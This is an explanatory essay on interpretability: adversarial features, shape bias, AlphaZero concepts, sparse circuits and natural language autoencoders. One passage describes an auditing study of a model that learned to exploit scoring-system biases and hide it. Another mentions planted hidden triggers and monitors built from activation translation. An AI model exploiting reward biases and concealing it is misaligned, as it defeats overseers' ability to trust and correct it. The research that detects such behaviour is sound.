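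Networks also respond to image changes that people can't see. In a well-known example, researchers made such a change to a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example.

Many researchers treated adversarial examples as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the tiny changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the category. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two categories, the label y is +1 or −1. With E for the average over all images, the definitions are:

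- A feature is **useful** if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0, which means that it is correlated with the label.
- A useful feature is **robust** if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0. The minimum is over every permitted small change δ, so the feature still helps after the worst of these changes.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any γ of 0 or more.

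Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.9 for one feature and 0.4 for another. If the permitted changes can lower the first average by 0.3, it is still 0.6, and the feature is robust. If they can lower the second by 1, it falls to −0.6, and the feature points to the wrong category.

An invisible change can have such a large effect because a feature may add up many pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a feature adds or subtracts each of them, changing each by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the total by about 30.7.

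To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that appears entirely mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they picked a new category, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always replacing "dog" with "cat".
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier gave the new category.
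4. They labelled the altered image with that category. A person would still see a dog, but the label said "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

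Random guessing would classify 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With random labels, visible features could have contributed a little to the accuracy, because the alterations may have changed them slightly too. Assigning labels by a fixed rule excludes that explanation, because a network that learned from visible features would call ordinary dogs cats, which could only lower its accuracy. The 43.7 percent accuracy must therefore come from patterns that people don't notice, which the network learned even though visible features also predicted the training labels.

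Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building training images that kept mainly the features used by a classifier that resisted small changes to images. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly accurate and much harder to fool.

### Real properties or artefacts

The experiment shows that some imperceptible patterns are useful, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

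It is also unclear what the useful patterns are. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes patterns he calls artefacts, which are neither random noise nor properties of the object. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps predict where the sun was, but the camera's lens produced it. He suggests that a network's processing might create similar artefacts.

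We shouldn't dismiss a pattern just because people can't perceive it, since it may still be a real property of the object. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can distinguish markings on plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A network might similarly detect real properties that human eyes miss.

Buckner proposes testing whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern lets researchers control the thing they are studying. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence on the first test. They trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also most easily fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they use similar patterns. However, all five were image classifiers, so they could share artefacts too.

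The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so an artefact like the scanner's faint line on every 9 would be useful in both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) therefore counts a feature as real only if networks can also learn good general representations from it, and argues that non-robust features do not meet this requirement.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a small change to the image could disrupt a feature even though people can easily name what it responds to. Failing the robustness test therefore doesn't show that a feature has no short description.

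### Newer and larger models

Scale alone has not reliably made networks rely on the same cues as people. The training method seems to matter more, and the results depend on the test.

Doshi and colleagues gave their test with rearranged pieces to two vision transformers of the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4 and 75.0 percent). The first, trained on labelled categories, recognised both animals in 23.6 percent of pairs. The second, SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, did so in 77.8 percent. SigLIP also learned from far more images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of text from that of more data. DINOv2, which learned without text, reached 61.1 percent. Its score fell sharply when the researchers prevented distant patches from exchanging information in its middle layers, so the model uses the arrangement of the pieces.

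Training with language also helped in two other comparisons. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders mostly relied on texture on a small version of ImageNet, while language-guided training made them rely markedly more on shape. Kim and colleagues found that both DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP preferred shape.

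Vision-language models rely on shape more than the older classifiers did but less than people do. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024 on the original conflict images and measured shape biases of 53 to 74 percent when the models chose from a list of categories.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including several closed commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Silhouettes have no texture, so a model has to use the outline. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, a large change from the networks of 2018.

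Athreya and Malladi also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same images, using

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of images. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

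Only four of the 34 models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the level of agreement between two people. The median for the other 30 was 78 percent of that level. Some of those 30 were as accurate as the top four and came from the same class of commercial models, so accuracy did not guarantee human-like mistakes. With only 80 images, the exact ranking is uncertain. The silhouettes had also been public for years, so some models may have trained on them.

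Silhouettes are an easy case because nothing competes with the outline. Lu and colleagues used a harder test, with pictures in which the parts of a natural scene together form a large abstract shape that people recognise easily. GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2 percent of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2 percent, even though they were told to look for it. A ResNet-50 reached 36.2 percent after training on the gradually improving images, compared with 8.7 percent after ordinary training. This is strong evidence that a change in training can achieve more than a large increase in size, although newer commercial models may do better than these two, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

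There is less evidence about imperceptible cues. Lu and colleagues say current vision systems are still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, and their training method made networks more resistant. But vulnerability could come from bugs as well as from useful non-robust features. To tell these causes apart in a large vision-language model, researchers would have to repeat the relabelling experiment with adversarial examples made for that model, which none of these studies did.

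## What interpretability can do when a feature has no name

Networks can classify images using patterns that people don't notice, and InceptionV1's middle layers contain units that nobody has managed to describe well. Such features are a problem for any explanation that consists of a list of named parts. But researchers usually want a name to help them with tasks such as predicting what a network will do, correcting its faults or learning something from it, and they can sometimes do these things without first naming the feature.

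### Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

A feature may lack a name only because people haven't learned the concept yet. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels, and became stronger than any person. Image classifiers, by contrast, learn from photographs people took and categories people chose, which could explain why some of their features are familiar.

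In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues first searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use. Engineers of other chess programs have written functions to measure many of these concepts, including passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). These are hand-designed features, like the stroke ends and loops in a digit reader. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the values of these features from AlphaZero's activations, in every part of the network and at many points during training.

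For many concepts, the probes were more accurate using the network's activations than using its input. The input already describes the whole board, so this shows that the network had computed something relevant to the concept. The researchers also used the concepts to predict how AlphaZero evaluated positions. Early in training, the value of each side's pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed very similarly in a second training run.

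A network trained without human examples therefore rediscovered much of what engineers had written into chess programs. But the probes usually reconstructed the concepts incompletely, and McGrath and colleagues note that their method measures correlation, not causation. The method also starts from a list of known concepts, so it can't find one that no player has thought of.

### Teaching unfamiliar chess concepts to grandmasters

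Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that such a list would miss. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, which a learner can acquire and then use to solve new problems. They selected concepts in four steps:

1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. They then searched for a direction in the activations that had a higher value along the chosen continuation.
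2. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions exemplifying the concept. It trained on some of these positions and had to solve others. For comparison, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
3. They tested whether the concept was new. They collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better.
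4. They turned the positions that best exemplified each remaining concept into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

As an example of the first step, suppose that three units have activations of 5, 2 and 4 along the chosen continuation, and 3, 2 and 4 along a rejected one. A direction with weights (1, 1, 1) has values of 11 and 9, so it distinguishes the two continuations. The weights (1, 0, 0) also distinguish them, with values of 5 and 3. The method selects the second direction because it minimises the total size of the weights, which tends to leave out irrelevant units.

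The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000. The rejected candidates were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since some represented known concepts and others applied to only a single position.

Four grandmasters then took part in a study, three of them rated above 2700, among the best players in the world. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so the counts in the table could be calculated from the reported percentages.

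| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. But the samples are small, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. A more serious weakness is that no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or became better at guessing AlphaZero's style of play. The researchers had made this comparison for the student network.

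One of the concepts shows how far someone can learn a feature without a name for it. Schut and colleagues describe it as involving plans that improve a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, but this fits many good chess moves, so it predicts little. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop, because the moved pawn will be a weakness later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

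The researchers acknowledge that provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies such ideas, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. The results are therefore better evidence that experts can learn unfamiliar combinations of known ideas than that they can learn entirely foreign ideas. The method is also hard to apply, because it needs experts who can already solve similar problems, and few fields have a program that can supply reliable answers.

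### Coining new words

People who have learned a concept from examples still need a way to refer to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and should develop new words to communicate them. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

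Interpretability researchers already coin informal names for features that have none, such as "high-low frequency detector" and "space bigram". Hewitt and colleagues go further by using new words to control a language model. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes them more varied.

Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so these two words show that people can teach a model a word for something they already understand. They don't show that the method can teach people a word for a concept that only the model has. A new word could also create a false sense of understanding. If researchers had named the cat and car unit in InceptionV1 a "catcar detector", the name could have made a mixture of three features seem like a single concept.

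*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good for noticing unfamiliar concepts, which has to happen before anyone can name them. It distinguishes tasks in which the researcher supplies a concept, to detect or change it, from tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover one. Disappointing results for autoencoders come from tasks with a supplied concept, as when probes matched bird attributes better than autoencoder latents did. For discovery, the paper suggests searching for unknown concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict a patient's health.

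A probe can't look for a concept that nobody has specified, so it is reasonable to use a dictionary for that. But a dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a program that uses a language model to write and score descriptions of them. A latent whose description scores badly could be a new concept, a mixture of concepts or a failure of the autoencoder, so a low score is only a reason to look more closely. The latents also vary with the random seed, and one run can miss the most interesting one.

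### Testing an explanation instead of a name

A researcher can also test whether an explanation of a feature makes correct predictions, without naming the feature. The weights in the hand-set copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors expressed a theory of how the originals work, and the copy passed such a test. An explanation can be a formula, a set of weights or a small program. The moment invariants used in character recognition, for example, had exact formulas but often no intuitive meaning.

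For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how a small language model trained on computer code decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The researchers traced the decision to three steps. The model first detects open brackets. One attention head then averages the detector's output over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

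The researchers call the average "nesting depth", which is a natural name because the average is normally higher inside a nested list. But the mechanism computes something slightly different, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the detector gives 1 for each open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15:

- A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes one bracket.
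- A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two.
- A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one.
- A flat list that follows a comment containing a stray bracket might have two open brackets in 12 tokens. The average is 0.17, so the model should wrongly close two.

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. Very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. The description of the mechanism predicted both errors, which someone who knew only the name "nesting depth" would not have expected.

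The same standard applies to features that nobody can put into words. A researcher could fit a formula or a second network to a feature's responses, then test it on new inputs, much as Ding and colleagues did with cells in mice. The explanation should also predict how changing the feature affects the original network's output.

However, prediction alone is not enough, because an exact copy of a network predicts all its responses without explaining any. A useful explanation has to be much simpler than the network, or at least let people work out consequences they couldn't otherwise foresee. An explanation can also fail outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. As a result, people can predict and perhaps control a feature but may not learn anything from it that they can apply elsewhere.

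### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Engineers can restrict the features a network may use instead of trying to explain the ones it learns. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and bill shape, then uses only those predictions to choose a category. A person can read the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

A concept bottleneck resembles Denker's zip-code reader, except that it learns to measure each concept from labelled examples. It shares the older system's main drawback. Someone has to list what to measure, and a missing concept can lower accuracy.

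A concept's score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the first stage of a digit classifier scores named concepts between 0 and 1, and the second stage uses those scores to identify the digit. One concept is "loop". Both a 6 and a 9 contain a loop, so knowing that a digit has one doesn't distinguish them. But the first stage might learn to give every 6 a "loop" score of 0.90 and every 9 a score of 0.98. A person would read both scores as "loop", while the second stage could separate the digits with a threshold of 0.94. The model would then rely on an unnamed feature encoded in small differences in the "loop" score.

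Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops this leak because the 6 and the 9 then have the same score. The classifier can't distinguish them unless engineers add another concept, such as "loop at the top". The rounded version therefore loses accuracy wherever the list of concepts is incomplete, while the leaky version can stay accurate for reasons that its concepts don't explain. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, since a score of 0.6 could mean that the loop has a small gap.

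*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations, names each latent by finding the closest match among CLIP's representations of words from a large vocabulary, and trains a classifier on the named latents. The classifier can therefore use concepts that nobody listed in advance. But every latent gets the closest word, even when no word fits, so the names need the same tests as any other labels.

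### Transformers with very few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted a network's connections instead of its concepts. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, that would leave each unit with an average of one weight instead of 1,000. With so few connections, it is harder for a network to spread a feature over many units.

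To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on its task.

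The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find where the quotation began and copies the second unit's value from there. If the value is positive, the model closes with a double mark. Both units have short descriptions, and the circuit contains no other steps.

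The readable, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser reduced its ability to predict code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still list both the computing demands and the difficulty of scaling as unsolved.

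The team also chose the three circuits it examined closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader evidence by testing explanations of single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had explanations that passed, far more than in ordinary models.

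Networks trained to be sparse can have readable parts, but ordinary networks may not have the same parts, because requiring sparsity may change which features a network learns. Gao and colleagues tried to address this problem by training a sparse model together with an ordinary one, using learned conversions between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

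The researchers think it is infeasible to fully explain the most capable models this way, and suggest that these models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, forcing them to use only simple parts would remove some of their abilities.

### From complete explanations to narrower questions

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything a network does. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but it now gives priority to work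 that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey explains that a complete account has proved difficult and that partial answers have become more urgent. Language models often write out their reasoning, which people can check for signs of trouble. But newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so this check may miss more. Investigators also need to find out why a model behaved badly in a particular case, which doesn't require explaining everything else the model can do.

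This change shows that people with extensive experience of the earlier approach no longer expect it to solve their most pressing problems soon. It isn't evidence that most features lack names, because a network could consist entirely of nameable features and still have too many to catalogue in time.

The simplest narrow tool is a probe for one chosen property, such as whether an image contains a hospital's logo. It takes little compute but leaves every other feature unexplained. Like any probe, it can't show by itself that the network uses the property.

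### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools use language models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, which allows more varied answers than the single number a probe gives. But the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained tools of this kind and found that simple rewording could raise or lower their scores by about 10 percent, and that the tools gave confident answers that were invented.

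Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need a question. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation, meaning the list of numbers in one layer at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate:

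share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the share explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These explanations helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. A probe would have helped only if they had already thought to test for the user's native language.

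The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. In one experiment, they prompted the model for an odd number but mentioned that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. They edited the explanation to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A similar edit, which changed a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", succeeded only about half the time.

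In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved strangely. The model had learned from invented documents about 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to exploit most of these biases and hide this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual biases but none for the general idea that connected them. This counts against relying on sparse autoencoders alone to discover unknown concepts, although these were trained only on general text.

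The explanations often contain false statements. For example, one explanation generated from a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims did not fall during training.

Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is also impractical to analyse every token in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

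### How a translator can impose human concepts

A researcher can catch a verbalizer's invented details fairly easily by comparing them with the original text. It is harder to notice when the verbalizer replaces an unfamiliar feature with the closest human concept, because it produces words even when no suitable word exists.

The training method makes this a real possibility. Before the main training, both parts of the autoencoder learned from summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was told to read a passage and imagine what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The summaries therefore reflect what Claude expected to be in the activations, not what anyone had found there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases", and the style of the summaries persisted throughout training.

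When the researchers skipped this preparation in early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't require human concepts, or even readable language. The final explanations are readable largely because the researchers started with readable summaries and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

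The latent for the letters "coff" shows how an inaccurate word could go uncorrected. Suppose a verbalizer writes "coffee" whenever this latent is active, and the reconstructor learns to activate the latent whenever it reads "coffee". The latent is then reconstructed perfectly, even in a passage about a coffin, but a person reading "coffee" would misunderstand what the latent represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text. This makes an arbitrary code unlikely, but an explanation that names a slightly wrong concept could still pass all three tests. Their accuracy tests are similarly limited, because they cover only information the researchers could anticipate, such as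 a user's occupation.

The autoencoders also leave 20 to 40 percent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could be unimportant detail, or it could include the features that are hardest to put into words. The researchers suggest that some information might be impossible to verbalise, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. A sparse autoencoder or a probe might still detect such a feature.

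Translating activations with a simpler tool than a full language model leaves less room for invention. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the J++ lens, which converts a layer's activations into a list of tokens using a single linear calculation. But its output is still limited to existing tokens, and the method filters out those that seem spurious. A feature that matches no word could appear as an odd collection of tokens, which the filter might then remove.

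### What to do with an unexplained feature

Suppose a researcher finds a latent in an image classifier that is active on photographs with nothing obvious in common. The following steps start with the cheaper checks and move on to more demanding ones:

1. Find out whether the feature matters. Remove it, or replace its value with the value from another image, and measure how the network's answers change. Then look for a similar latent in an untrained copy of the network. If removing the feature has little effect, or the untrained copy has it too, it is a low priority.
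2. Find out whether it is a separate feature. Train the autoencoder again with several seeds. If only the group of dimensions around it recurs, study that group as a whole, as with the orientation of curves.
3. Write the best short description and test it on new images, including some that activate the latent only moderately and some near misses that should not activate it. A translator or an automatic labeller can suggest descriptions, but shouldn't be the only judge of them. If a description predicts well, the feature is nameable, and coining a word for it may be useful.
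4. If no description works, try teaching the feature through examples. Show people images with their activations, then ask them to predict the activations for new images. A second group should study examples of an unrelated latent. If the first group does clearly better, people can learn the concept even though nobody can yet state it.
5. If people can't learn it, fit a formula or a small model to the responses. Test its predictions on unfamiliar images and on the effects of changing the latent. If they hold, the researcher can predict and control the feature without naming it.
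6. If this fails too, ask only what the application requires. For a medical classifier, the question might be whether the feature depends on which hospital took the scan. The researcher can test this by changing signs of the hospital in the image while leaving the patient's anatomy alone.

If the last test is inconclusive and a mistake would be serious, it is safer to use a system with readable parts, even a somewhat less accurate one, or to leave the decision to a person. If a mistake would be less serious, the researcher can keep using the network but should leave the latent unlabelled and record which descriptions failed, since a wrong label could discourage others from investigating it.
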